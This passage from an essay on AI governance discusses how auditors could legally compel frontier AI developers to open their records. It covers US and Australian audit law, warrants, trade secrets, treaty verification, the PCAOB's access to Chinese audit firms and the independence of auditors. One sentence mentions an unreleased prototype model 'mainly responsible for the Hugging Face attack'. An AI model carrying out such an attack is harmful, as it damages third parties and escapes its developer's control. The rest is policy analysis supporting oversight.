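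Australia's *Auditor-General Act 1997* goes further. It lets the Auditor-General carry out a performance audit of a "Commonwealth partner", a body that receives federal money, directly or through others, to help achieve a government purpose. The Auditor-General can audit a private partner at any time without asking a minister, but the audit may cover only the partner's work towards that purpose. If an AI company built a chatbot for the tax office, the Auditor-General could examine how well the chatbot worked, but not a test of whether the company's next model could help someone make biological weapons.

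Australia's Auditor-General has unusually strong powers to gather evidence, and can direct any person to produce documents or testify under oath. Neither legal privilege nor the risk of self-incrimination excuses a refusal, although prosecutors generally can't use the answers against the person who gave them. Audit staff who leak what they learn can go to prison for two years. But the fine for defying a direction is only 30 penalty units, roughly A$10,000 for an individual, which would do little to deter a frontier developer.

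### Which legal hook fits AI developers

Government contracts are the most obvious basis for access, because frontier developers sell to governments. In 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. But in *Bowsher v. Merck* (1983), the US Supreme Court read GAO's right to contractors' records narrowly. GAO wanted the drug company Merck's cost records for several fixed-price contracts, and the Court denied it records of research, marketing and administrative costs that Merck had not charged to those contracts. A similar limit could keep an auditor from seeing records of most of the research behind an AI model. A company could also avoid the audit by turning down government work.

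Subsidies have the same weakness. If a state helps pay for a data centre, its auditor can check whether the company built it and created the promised jobs. A legislature could demand wider access in return for the subsidy, but the condition would apply only to developers that accepted one.

The public-resource argument from India is harder to apply to AI developers. They use land, electricity and published writing, but they don't normally pay the state a share of their revenue for using a resource it owns. Even if a data centre stood on federal land, an Indian-style audit would cover the rent, not the developer's safety tests.

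Regulated status is the best fit for AI developers, and it is the basis Congress used for energy companies. The government relied on those companies' figures to make decisions about fuel, so it had a reason to verify them. Officials deciding how to respond to a powerful AI model likewise rely on its developer's account of what the model can do. The public has an interest in the records because of the danger and the government's reliance on the information, regardless of who paid for the training run.

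Copying the energy law's provision on voluntary information would be a mistake for AI. If a developer exposed itself to an audit whenever it told CAISI about a safety problem, its lawyers would advise it to say less. Energy companies had less room to withhold information because the energy agency could require reports from them under another section of the US Code. A law on AI should therefore cover every developer above a size threshold and require a minimum set of safety reports from each, so that no company above the threshold could avoid an audit by disclosing less.

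### When an auditor needs a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In May 1978 the Supreme Court held in *Marshall v. Barlow's* that workplace safety inspectors needed a warrant to enter a business that refused them. A judge could issue the warrant without evidence of a violation if the inspection followed a neutral plan. The energy law's entry clause, which Congress wrote three years earlier, requires only credentials and a notice. After *Barlow's*, a refinery could probably have demanded that GAO get a warrant too.

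The Court makes an exception for closely regulated industries, but in *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) it counted only four, liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards, and refused to add hotels. A government lawyer could argue that frontier AI resembles mining because an accident could kill people. However, AI has a much shorter history of regulation, and a legislature would be unwise to base an audit law on an exception that the Court has kept so narrow.

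The warrant rule would obstruct an AI auditor less than it obstructs a mine inspector, because most of the evidence is digital and the auditor can demand it by subpoena. The Court has long allowed agencies to subpoena company records without a warrant if the inquiry is within their legal authority, the demand is reasonably specific and the records are relevant. Under *Patel*, the company must also have a chance to seek review by a neutral decision-maker before it faces a penalty. The energy law already provides that chance for written orders, which a company can challenge in the federal appeals court in Washington. The company owes no penalty for any period when the order is suspended.

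Surprise visits would still matter if the auditor suspected a company of deleting logs. The auditor could ask a judge for a warrant for such a visit without telling the company first.

### Trade secrets, privacy and classified work

The energy laws gave GAO access to records even if they contained commercial secrets, but controlled what it could do with them afterwards. Under the 1974 act, GAO may not publish trade secrets but must share them in confidence with other federal agencies and congressional committees that ask. If disclosing geological data would seriously harm its owner, the 1975 act allows GAO to give the data only to a committee of Congress.

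GAO added protections of its own. It told the pipeline company that it tried to keep proprietary data out of its reports. If a committee had to see the data, GAO would send them separately, with a warning that they were sensitive, and give the company at least ten days' notice so it could object.

These rules would be too loose for AI developers. A rival that obtained a model's weights would have the model itself, and some test results could help a terrorist. Federal agencies also buy AI systems and might want to know how a supplier's competitor trains its models, so the auditor should not have to give secrets to every agency that requests them. Members of Congress could also disclose secrets in floor speeches, for which the Constitution protects them from prosecution. Committee members could read the most sensitive material in a secure room without receiving copies.

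The energy law's penalty for leaking geological data is defective because it refers to penalties in another section, which the official Code no longer prints because the powers behind it expired in 1981. A new law should state its own penalty, and Australia's penalty of two years in prison would be a reasonable starting point.

A developer might also argue that compulsory access takes its property without compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can be property, and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses data it had promised to keep secret. The ruling concerned disclosure and the use of one company's data to benefit another, so it gives weaker support to an objection against an auditor who keeps the records confidential. It still means that, before companies hand over any records, Congress should decide what the auditor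 can publish.

Incident records raise a separate problem because they may contain private conversations between users and a model. GAO's general access law requires the agency to store personal information in a way that prevents unwarranted invasions of privacy. Federal law also restricts when some online services can give the government the contents of users' messages, and how far those restrictions apply to chatbots is unsettled. An auditor could avoid much of the difficulty by asking for transcripts with names and other identifying details removed, and by seeking a court order in the rare cases where a user's identity mattered.

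Some developers do classified work for defence and intelligence agencies. GAO cannot use its general subpoena power to obtain records about activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. A president could use this designation to shield a favoured developer. The energy law grants a separate subpoena power without that restriction, and an AI law could do the same while requiring security clearances and a classified annex for the findings.

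### The energy clause rewritten for AI developers

The table shows how a legislature could adapt the 1975 energy law, taking some details from Australia and the 2026 House bills.

| Element | Energy law | Version for AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Companies that report energy information, and large oil companies | Every company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever its revenue, and the suppliers of computing power for its training runs |
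| Question for the auditor | Is the energy information accurate, reliable and adequate? | Are the company's safety claims accurate, reliable and adequate, and did it follow its own safety rules? |
| Evidence | Books, records, papers and other documents | The same, plus logs, code, test results, incident and security records, board papers and supervised access to models |
| Who can start an audit | The Comptroller General may, and must if a committee asks | The same, but the auditor decides the scope and methods |
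| Compulsion | Subpoenas, and written questions under order | The same, plus a duty on staff to explain the records, with no company lawyer as the only contact |
| Entry | Credentials and written notice | The same, with a warrant if the company refuses or the auditor needs surprise |
| Copies | GAO may copy relevant records | The auditor may copy ordinary records but must examine model weights and dangerous test results on the company's premises |
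| Penalty | Up to $10,000 a day, set by the Comptroller General | Up to $1 million a day, set by a court |
| Report | To the agency that received the information, or to the committee that asked | To the legislature and the public, with the company's comments and a confidential annex |
| Secrets | Special protection for geological data | Special protection for weights, training methods, dangerous information and users' identities, with a prison term for leaks |

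The clause covers companies based on how much computing power they use, so it would include a developer that kept its models for internal use and had almost no sales. Such a developer could avoid coverage under the FRONTIER Act. The clause also covers suppliers, so that the auditor can check the developer's records against theirs. It would apply to any records the company controls, although those held abroad raise further questions.

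Because of *Bowsher v. Synar*, a court would set the penalty. A developer would be fined only for refusing to cooperate with the auditor, not for having an unsafe model.

The legislature would also need to set record-keeping rules for developers, equivalent to common accounting practices. Developers would have to record the start, end and computing power of every large run, the date and set-up of each safety test, and the date when employees first used each new model, and keep these records for perhaps five years. Without this duty, a company could truthfully answer a subpoena by saying the records did not exist.

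Suppose a developer reports to CAISI that it completed all 12 tests in its safety policy before its own staff began to use a new model. A Senate committee asks the auditor to verify the claim. The auditor sends a written order for the test logs, the internal access records, and the messages in which managers approved the model, and gives the developer 20 days to comply.

The company supplies the logs but withholds a memo about one failed test because the company's lawyers commissioned it. US courts normally respect legal privilege, and the energy law does not override it. If Congress had copied the Australian rule, the auditor could read the memo, and the company could still claim privilege against anyone else who sued for it. Without that rule, the auditor would have to do without the memo and ask for the underlying test results, since sending facts to a lawyer doesn't make them privileged.

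The access records show that 300 employees began using the model on March 3, but two of the 12 tests are dated March 9 in the logs. The auditors interview the engineers who ran the late tests, compare the dates with the data centre's records, and then send the company a draft report. The company replies that the early version had weaker abilities, so the auditors test a saved copy of that version at the company's offices and find that its abilities were nearly the same. In the published report, they state that the company's claim was false for two tests and include the company's reply. They put the details of the dangerous abilities in the confidential annex.

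## Whether access to developers' records needs a treaty

A US court could enforce every step of that audit if the developer, its engineers and its data centres were all in the United States, but often they will not all be there. Developers rent computing power abroad and sell to people in countries where they have no office. Some developers work in China, where a US court order has little effect. Some researchers therefore argue that inspection of frontier AI has to start with a treaty.

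An auditor could do most of its work without a treaty. A state can order companies on its territory to open their records, and can demand the same of foreign companies that want to sell there. In 2022, US inspectors used this kind of pressure to gain access to Chinese accounting firms. But it does not work on a rival's military project or on a company that needs nothing from the inspecting state, and only a treaty is likely to open their records.

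### The argument for a treaty first

The most ambitious treaty proposals aim to halt AI development and would use inspections to verify that everyone has stopped. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, and would have to approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The House bills on private auditors start at 10²⁶ operations, so the treaty would ban every new model they cover. It would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility.

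Inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access to the chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which builds on the same draft, suggests that the inspectors could work for a technical body with staff from some of the signatory states.

The main reason for starting with a treaty is competition. Scher and his co-authors estimate that a US pause would buy about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint US-Chinese halt would buy perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain that rivals refuse to go first because a state that limits its own AI may fall behind and gain little safety in return. A carelessly built system that could help terrorists make weapons of mass destruction would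 be dangerous whichever country had built it.

A developer that disliked its auditor could also train its next model in another country, or put the research in a foreign subsidiary and argue that the auditor has no right to the subsidiary's files. If several countries adopted the same rules, the developer would have fewer places to move this work.

No state has a right to inspect another's secret projects. Since the *Lotus* case of 1927, international courts have held that a state may not exercise its powers on another's territory without permission. A government hiding a military AI project will not give that permission.

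The competition argument is much stronger against a halt than against an audit. A developer that has to stop training falls behind its rivals, but it can keep training while it shows its logs to an auditor that has no veto. The audit takes staff time and creates some risk that secrets will leak. A legislature could accept those burdens without waiting for China, because knowing that a domestic model is dangerous is useful whatever rivals do. The competition argument becomes strong again if the findings are bad enough that the legislature wants to slow the developer down.

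The point about secret projects is harder to answer, although a treaty would only partly solve the problem. Baker and colleagues distinguish checking the computing that a party declares from making sure that it has not hidden any. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes from a single analysis that a hidden facility with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s is detectable, and says that smaller ones may or may not be. Scher's draft sets the limit at 16 chips, so finding facilities between that size and 10,000 chips would depend on informers, intelligence agencies and records of chip sales. *How to Catch a GPU* also warns that law, commerce and sovereignty may obstruct inspectors before technology does, and it does not work out how the United States and China would check each other.

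Much of the technology does not exist yet either. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks. Three use hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues conclude that the last three could give states some assurance with relatively little preparation, but that states could probably evade the hardware checks until research makes substantial progress.

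The methods that work best today do not require a treaty when the data centre is in the auditor's own country. A national auditor could already use whistleblowers, interviews and visits to data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as feasible now, though labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical inspection can often substitute for missing technology, and that the methods it describes could also be used for domestic regulation.

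### How nuclear inspectors get into a country

Supporters of an AI treaty often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. Its inspectors need a state's consent twice. A state without nuclear weapons first joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, and promises not to acquire such weapons and to accept safeguards. It then signs a separate agreement with the IAEA that sets out what the inspectors may see.

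The state declares its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it. Inspectors compare the accounts with the facility's records, measure the material, and check the seals and cameras they left on earlier visits. States can also sign an additional protocol that lets inspectors visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice. The agency also studies satellite images and takes environmental samples, because traces of uranium on a wall can reveal work that a state never declared. A training run leaves no such residue, although a large data centre's power and cooling are difficult to hide.

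Nuclear treaty inspectors depend on records that the state collects from its own nuclear industry. An AI treaty would need similar records, and a country with a working domestic auditor would already have many of them.

The treaty also lets the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, keep their military programmes closed. The two leading AI states would be in the same position, so the arms treaties between Washington and Moscow are a better comparison. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes the START treaty of 1991 as perhaps the closest precedent, because the two rivals agreed on detailed limits and elaborate ways of checking them. Inspections under its successor, New START, stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, three years before the treaty was due to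 expire.

States have evaded or abandoned nuclear safeguards too. North Korea refused a special inspection of two sites in 1993 and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Syria, a party to the treaty, built a facility that Israel bombed in 2007, before any inspector had seen it. The IAEA later judged that the facility was very likely an undeclared reactor.

Inspectors would have less to measure in AI systems than in missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a problem under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, although the two looked alike from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring radiation because their warheads differed. No comparable measurement can yet show whether an AI system will cause harm. This is a serious difficulty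 for a treaty that limits dangerous abilities, but it matters less to an auditor who checks whether a company ran the tests it reported.

### What a state can demand without a treaty

A state has full legal authority over companies, staff and data centres on its territory, and could use it by passing a domestic access law. It can also often compel a company operating there to produce records held abroad. In 1984, a US appeals court upheld a fine of about $1.8 million against the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank with a branch in Miami, for its delay in producing records from its Caribbean branches. The bank had argued that local secrecy law prevented it from complying.

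The same approach would cover the training logs of a US developer that rented chips in Norway or the United Arab Emirates, since the developer would control the logs wherever it stored them. The developer would therefore gain little by moving only the training run abroad. It would gain more by moving the whole company, but it would have to persuade its staff to leave and would still want American customers. If the host country forbade the export of the records, a US court would have to weigh the two countries' laws against each other.

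Even with a treaty, a legislature would normally have to act. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for international inspections of private chemical plants, but Congress passed a separate law in 1998 to govern those inspections in the United States. If the owner refuses entry, the government has to obtain a warrant. An AI treaty would raise the same questions about warrants and trade secrets as a domestic audit law, so a legislature would save time by settling them first.

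Foreign developers are harder to reach, but most want customers in large markets. The EU's AI Act makes use of this by applying to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A company from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it before placing a model on the market. The representative checks that the developer has written the required technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and gives it to the AI Office on request. If the representative believes the developer is breaking its obligations, it must resign and tell the office why. Developers of open-source models do not need a representative unless the models pose systemic risk.

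The AI Office can therefore get documents about a Californian model from someone in Dublin or Paris, and use its other powers if the documents are inadequate. It can't send officials into the developer's San Francisco offices without US consent, but a developer that refuses to answer risks its European revenue.

A developer could respond to a country's demand for records by leaving its market. In May 2023, Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but two days later he said it had no plans to leave. A country of five million that demanded training logs would have much less bargaining power than the EU, which has about 450 million people, and might lose access to the model. Small countries could improve their position by adopting the same requirements together.

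The AI Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and its rules for general-purpose models apply only once a model reaches the EU market. Those rules would probably not have covered the prototype mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had not intended to release it. A legislature could close this gap by allowing developers into its market only if they provide records from the whole company, including records on models kept for internal use. No jurisdiction with a large market has imposed this condition, so it is uncertain whether developers would accept it.

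### How US inspectors got into Chinese accounting firms

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of US-listed companies and inspects audit firms in more than 50 jurisdictions. China obstructed its inspections in the mainland and Hong Kong for over a decade. Chinese authorities cited state secrets laws, among other objections, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2022).

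Investors continued to buy the shares until a scandal made the risk obvious. In April 2020, the coffee chain Luckin, listed in New York, disclosed that employees had invented about $300 million of sales. That December, the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act became law. It required the US stock market regulator to ban trading in companies that used the affected audit firms if the PCAOB found for three consecutive years that China was obstructing its inspections.

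The threat of a trading ban put pressure on the Chinese government, which could allow access to the files. Accounting firms could not hand them over without breaking Chinese law, and fining the firms would not have changed that law. A ban would have hurt large Chinese companies that the government wanted to protect. The PCAOB made its first findings of obstruction in 2021, so China had about two years to reach an agreement.

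It took less than one. On August 26, 2022, the PCAOB signed a Statement of Protocol with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. The three agencies signed for themselves, and no legislature had to ratify the document. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) on the agreement lists its three main terms:

- The PCAOB alone chooses which firms, audits and possible violations to examine, without consulting the Chinese authorities.
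- Its staff can see complete audit files and keep the information they need.
- They can interview and take testimony from everyone involved in the audits.

The PCAOB tested whether the signed agreement gave it access in practice. Its staff picked two firms, KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong, and deliberately chose the kinds of audits that China had previously kept closed, including those of large state-owned companies. More than 30 staff then worked in Hong Kong for nine weeks. When one firm disclosed new information on the first day, they added an eighth audit. They also asked for two document transfers at different times to see whether the authorities would meet the deadlines.

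According to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022), the Chinese authorities met both deadlines, redacted nothing and arranged every interview. On December 15, the board withdrew its findings of obstruction. Later that month, Congress still cut the period before a trading ban from three years to two.

The PCAOB was judging the success of its own agreement, but its inspectors' findings make its account more credible. In May 2023, the PCAOB reported that the auditors had failed to gather enough evidence in all four of the KPMG audits its staff examined and in three of the four PricewaterhouseCoopers audits. If China had shown the inspectors only the best files, they would probably have found fewer problems. The board said such high rates were not unexpected in a first inspection. The two firms accounted for 40% of the market for audits of US-listed companies by mainland and Hong Kong firms, and the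 board expected its inspections to cover 99% of that market by the end of 2023.

In November 2023, the board went on to fine three China-based firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to the PCAOB's *All International Updates*. In July 2026, it revoked the registration of a small Hong Kong firm over its work on six audits, as Ho (2026) reports in *PCAOB issues first enforcement order since January*.

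The arrangement still exists, but US officials are less sure that it works. *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026) reported in February that the head of the SEC, the US stock market regulator, wanted new PCAOB members to look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement. In October, the PCAOB's chairman visited mainland China for the first time and watched an inspection in Shanghai, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026), in the Chinese business publication Caixin, says the US side repeated that it would not lower its standards in China. Four years after the signing, an agreement between agencies was still getting inspectors into China, while the inspections under New START had ended, although accounting files are much less sensitive than missiles.

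Frontier AI is somewhere between the two. A Chinese developer's training records may interest the army as well as the company, and the Chinese government would protect them more firmly than it would a coffee chain's accounts. The US government would probably react the same way to a Chinese auditor. In September 2026, it even asked to review American models before Britain, an ally, could test them.

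The threat also works only on companies that need the market. Two weeks before the 2022 agreement, five large state-owned Chinese companies announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. An AI developer could likewise give up US customers to keep its records closed. A developer that lets anyone download its model's weights, as DeepSeek has done, might lose little from a ban on sales, because Americans who already had the weights could keep using them.

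US export controls offer a second example of inspection by informal agreement. American officials visit buyers abroad to check that sensitive goods are where the buyer said they would be. In China, they do this under a 2004 understanding between the two countries' commerce ministries. Since October 2022, a Chinese company has risked tighter US trade restrictions if its government blocks a check for 60 days.

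The same checks could help an auditor confirm what is in an overseas data centre. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes on-site inspection of exported chips as established but invasive. It also describes a less intrusive test, which times a chip's replies to trusted servers at known locations. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. The test doesn't show what the chip is doing, so the auditor would still need the developer's records.

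### How audit offices work together across borders

SAIs often examine the same problem in several countries at once, and they do not need a treaty to do so because each one stays within its own jurisdiction. INTOSAI's guidance describes three ways to do this. In a joint audit, auditors from several SAIs form one team and usually write one report for all their countries. In a parallel audit, each SAI uses its own team and reports to its own parliament, but all the SAIs study the same subject at roughly the same time. A coordinated audit mixes the two, for example by adding a shared report to the national ones.

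Between May 2024 and December 2025, twelve SAIs examined how well their governments were preparing to use AI. Israel's SAI coordinated the work, and the others were from Albania, Estonia, France, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Switzerland. SAI Israel (2026) announced the final report on March 30, 2026. The title is *Parallel Audit on AI* (EUROSAI, 2026), but the work was a coordinated audit by the definitions of INTOSAI, of which EUROSAI is the European regional group.

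The participants voted online for the subjects they cared about most and chose nine, including budgets, security and staffing. They turned these into more than 92 questions. Some needed a yes or no, and others a figure or a longer answer. The coordinators sorted the longer answers into common categories to compare countries. The group held ten meetings, and every SAI could comment on the draft.

They found that governments were adopting AI faster than they could show that it worked. Every country reported a shortage of AI experts, and fewer than half had a clearly defined AI budget. All had a body responsible for oversight, but only about half had published guidelines. The comparison also gave each SAI a benchmark. The National Audit Office of Estonia's *Parallel audit of 12 countries on the implementation of artificial intelligence solutions* (2026) concluded that Estonian authorities were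 at a fairly similar level to the others, a finding that an audit of Estonia alone could not have produced. The National Audit Office of Lithuania's *International audit* (2026) pointed to a lack of specialists and unresolved security problems.

The audit gave nobody new powers. The SAIs' mandates differed, and each had to gather evidence under national law. Not all could get answers to every question. They also kept control of their own publications. The shared report includes national reports from six of the 12, while five others had not confirmed that they would publish one. This flexibility makes cooperation easy to start, but it leaves gaps in the results.

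Auditors of AI developers could copy the method. Suppose a developer sells the same model in Britain, France and the United States, and each country's auditor uses its own law to make the developer disclose which safety tests it completed before release. If the developer told the French auditor about a failed test but not the American one, comparing the replies would expose the difference. The three auditors could also divide the work, with the American auditor examining the training logs and the other two relying on its conclusions.

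The auditors would need permission to exchange confidential records, because secrecy laws would normally prevent it. Without that permission, they could still share questions, methods and published findings, which would help a small office that lacks specialists.

Cooperation also requires an audit institution that other governments can trust. China has an SAI, the National Audit Office, but it belongs to the State Council, the country's cabinet. If it reported that a Chinese developer's safety claims were accurate, foreign governments would want to see the evidence for themselves. A PCAOB-style agreement could let them, but only if China had a reason to sign it.

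### Which cases need a treaty

The table assumes that a country has given its auditor statutory access to developers' records.

| Case | What the auditor needs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic developer | Statute. A court can enforce demands for any records the company controls. | Foreign secrecy laws may cover some records held abroad. |
| Foreign developer selling here | Market conditions, set by statute. The developer supplies records or loses the right to sell. | A small market has little bargaining power, and visits to the developer's offices need its home country's consent. |
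| Overseas data centre | Statute or market conditions for the developer's records, and an informal agreement with the host country for visits | The host can end the visits at any time. |
| Foreign developer not selling here | An informal agreement with an auditor in the developer's country, or a treaty if that country refuses or its auditor is not independent | The inspecting state has little to offer or threaten. |
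| State military project | Statute for the country's own project, with security clearances for the auditors. A treaty for another state's project. | A rival can hide sites, refuse inspections or leave the treaty. |

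## What protects an auditor's independence, and how well it holds

Foreign governments could doubt an American audit as much as a Chinese one if the president could dismiss the auditor, or if the auditor's staff hoped to work for the developer the following year.

Independence from the government and independence from companies require different protections. An auditor is independent of the government if ministers cannot dismiss the auditor, withhold its funding or decide its findings. Independence from a company also requires that the auditor's staff gain nothing by pleasing the company. INTOSAI wrote its principles mainly to protect auditors from governments, because SAIs audit governments. An auditor of AI developers would need protection from both governments and companies.

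| Safeguard | Protection from the government | Protection from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The legislature or a cross-party panel selects the head. | The law excludes anyone who holds shares in a developer or recently worked for one. |
| Tenure | One long term, so the head never has to seek reappointment | A waiting period before the head can join a developer |
| Removal | Only for causes listed in the law, and never by the executive alone | A company's complaint about a report is not a cause. |
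| Budget | The office asks the legislature directly for money. | The office takes no fees, gifts or free computing power. |
| Choice of audits | No minister can start or stop an audit. | No company can refuse an audit or choose the team. |
| Immunity | Prosecutors cannot charge auditors over their official findings. | Companies cannot sue auditors personally over a report. |

US law already provides most of the immunity. Federal employees, including those of the legislative branch, are generally not personally liable for ordinary civil wrongs, such as libel, that they commit while doing their jobs. The other five safeguards are harder to secure.

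### How well the safeguards hold

The World Bank's SAI independence index, published in 2021, rated the audit offices of 118 countries on ten indicators. These covered each office's legal framework, appointment of its head, mandate, types of audit, choice of what to audit, access to records, reporting, and control over its money, staff and operations. Very few offices earned full marks, and many lacked control over their own budgets and staff.

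The INTOSAI Development Initiative, which helps SAIs in developing countries, surveys SAIs every three years. In 2020, 44% reported full access to the information they needed, down from 70% in 2017. In the 2023 survey, SAIs again reported government interference in their budgets. An office may exaggerate its difficulties to win support or play them down to avoid a quarrel with its government, so the size of the fall matters more than the exact percentages.

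Good laws do not always protect an auditor from a determined government. Ghana's constitution protects its Auditor-General from dismissal much as it protects a senior judge. In mid-2020 the president instead ordered the Auditor-General, Daniel Domelevo, to take 123 days of accumulated leave. Domelevo was in a legal dispute with a senior minister at the time. He objected, and the president's office lengthened the leave to 167 days. When he returned in March 2021, the audit service's board declared that he had already passed retirement age. The Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that the leave order was unconstitutional, but by then he had been out of office for two years.

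Legislatures can also threaten their own auditors. In July 2025 the House Appropriations Committee proposed cutting GAO's budget from about $812 million to $415 million, but Congress kept it level. An AI auditor would cost far less, so a hostile committee could halve its budget with little public attention, and the developers could lobby for the cut. A legislature could reduce this risk by approving funding several years in advance, though a later legislature could reverse the decision.

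### Why the auditor cannot also enforce the law

Two Supreme Court rulings, forty years apart, make it very difficult under the US Constitution to give an auditor both protection from the president and power over companies.

The earlier ruling, *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), concerned a law that set falling limits on the federal deficit. If the deficit was going to exceed the limit, the Comptroller General had to work out the necessary spending cuts, and the president had to order them. The Court struck down this arrangement because the Comptroller General was executing a law, yet Congress could vote to remove him for reasons as broad as inefficiency or neglect of duty. An officer who fears dismissal by Congress has reason to obey it, so Congress would in effect have been executing its own law.

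Justice White argued in dissent that the danger was remote. Congress had never removed a Comptroller General, and still has not. The watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) explains in *The changing of GAO's guard* that Congress can remove one only by impeachment or by a joint resolution for cause. A former Comptroller General points out in The Hill that a joint resolution also needs the president's signature. If the president vetoes it, Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both houses to override the veto.

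The later ruling concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection and competition agency. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners, although the law let him remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. He cited none of these, telling them instead that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court upheld the dismissals by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court. The majority held that these are all executive powers, which the Constitution gives to the president, so the president must be able to dismiss the people who use them.

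Chief Justice Roberts's main argument for this rule was accountability. Voters cannot dismiss an FTC commissioner, but they can vote out a president who is responsible for what the commissioner does. If the president cannot remove the commissioner, voters do not know whom to blame. Roberts added that agencies independent of the president are still subject to politics, because they tend to become more obedient to Congress. That concern applies to an AI auditor in the legislative branch, which would depend on a few committees for its money and many of its requests.

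According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Justice Sotomayor argued in the dissent that the Constitution does not mention removal, that the founders disagreed about it, and that Congress had relied on independent agencies since 1887. She also predicted "chaos" in the lower courts, because the majority had not settled what would happen to specialised courts, lower-ranking officials and civil servants. The accountability argument is weaker for an auditor than for the FTC, because an auditor who only publishes findings gives voters more information about whom to blame.

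Together, the rulings leave little room for an auditor that is both powerful and independent. Under *Bowsher*, an auditor whom Congress can remove may not execute the law. *Slaughter* lets the president dismiss an auditor who executes the law against private companies. Congress can therefore keep the auditor independent of the president only by limiting it to investigation.

The majority did allow Congress to establish independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". It cited *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), which treated powers to investigate and inform as possible aids to legislation. GAO fits this description when it studies a subject and reports to Congress.

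A developer could use a different passage of *Slaughter* to argue that compulsory audits are an exercise of executive power. In it, the majority described investigative powers as "quintessentially executive" when it criticised the old precedent, and stated that an agency exercises executive power when it executes a mandate from Congress against private parties. The auditor could answer that congressional committees have long subpoenaed private companies to inform legislation, and that Congress can ask its own staff to do the same. The auditor has the better argument, in part because GAO's energy audits worked this way, but no court has decided the question since *Slaughter*.

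Subpoenas raise a narrower problem, which is that a court might not let a legislative auditor sue a developer that ignored a demand for records, because the Supreme Court places the discretion to sue at the core of executive power. If the Justice Department had to bring the case, a president could protect the developer by blocking the suit. Congress could provide a second route through the Senate, which has had a statutory right since 1978 to ask a federal court to enforce its own subpoenas against private parties. A Senate majority friendly to the developer could still decline to use that route.

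Someone else, such as the Commerce Department or a state attorney general, would have to impose penalties or order a developer to stop a release. These rulings do not restrict how states organise their own governments. California could create an auditor that is both protected from the governor and able to fine developers, if its own constitution allowed it and Congress did not override the law.

### Why the Federal Reserve is an exception

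On the day it decided *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court protected one independent agency, the Federal Reserve. In *Trump v. Cook*, the justices voted five to four to let Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, stay in office while the case continued. President Trump had tried to remove her in August 2025 over alleged false statements on mortgage agreements. Justice Kavanaugh wrote separately that the ruling did not decide whether the president could lawfully remove Cook for cause (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*).

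According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the decision had two main parts. First, under the Federal Reserve's law, "cause" for removing a governor must mean unfitness for the job, not a wish for a more agreeable governor, and the president must explain the evidence and give the governor a chance to respond by a stated deadline. Second, on the Constitution, the majority reasoned that Congress had kept the First and Second Banks of the United States, founded in 1791 and 1816, free of presidential control because political interference in monetary policy was dangerous, and that the Federal Reserve continues this tradition.

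An AI auditor in the executive branch would have trouble claiming the same exception. Political interference in safety findings could be as harmful as interference in interest rates, but the exception depends on history as well as harm. The closest early counterpart to a public auditor was the Comptroller of the Treasury, created in 1789. The *Slaughter* majority pointed out that James Madison had proposed a fixed term for that officer "unless sooner removed by the President".

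Congress might instead make the auditor an "inferior officer", who works under a more senior official. *A President Unbound*, an essay in the California Law Review, recounts that in 1988 the Court allowed Congress to protect from dismissal an independent counsel who investigated high officials. The Congressional Research Service considers it uncertain whether Congress can still protect inferior officers this way after *Slaughter*. Even if it can, the auditor would work under someone the president could dismiss.

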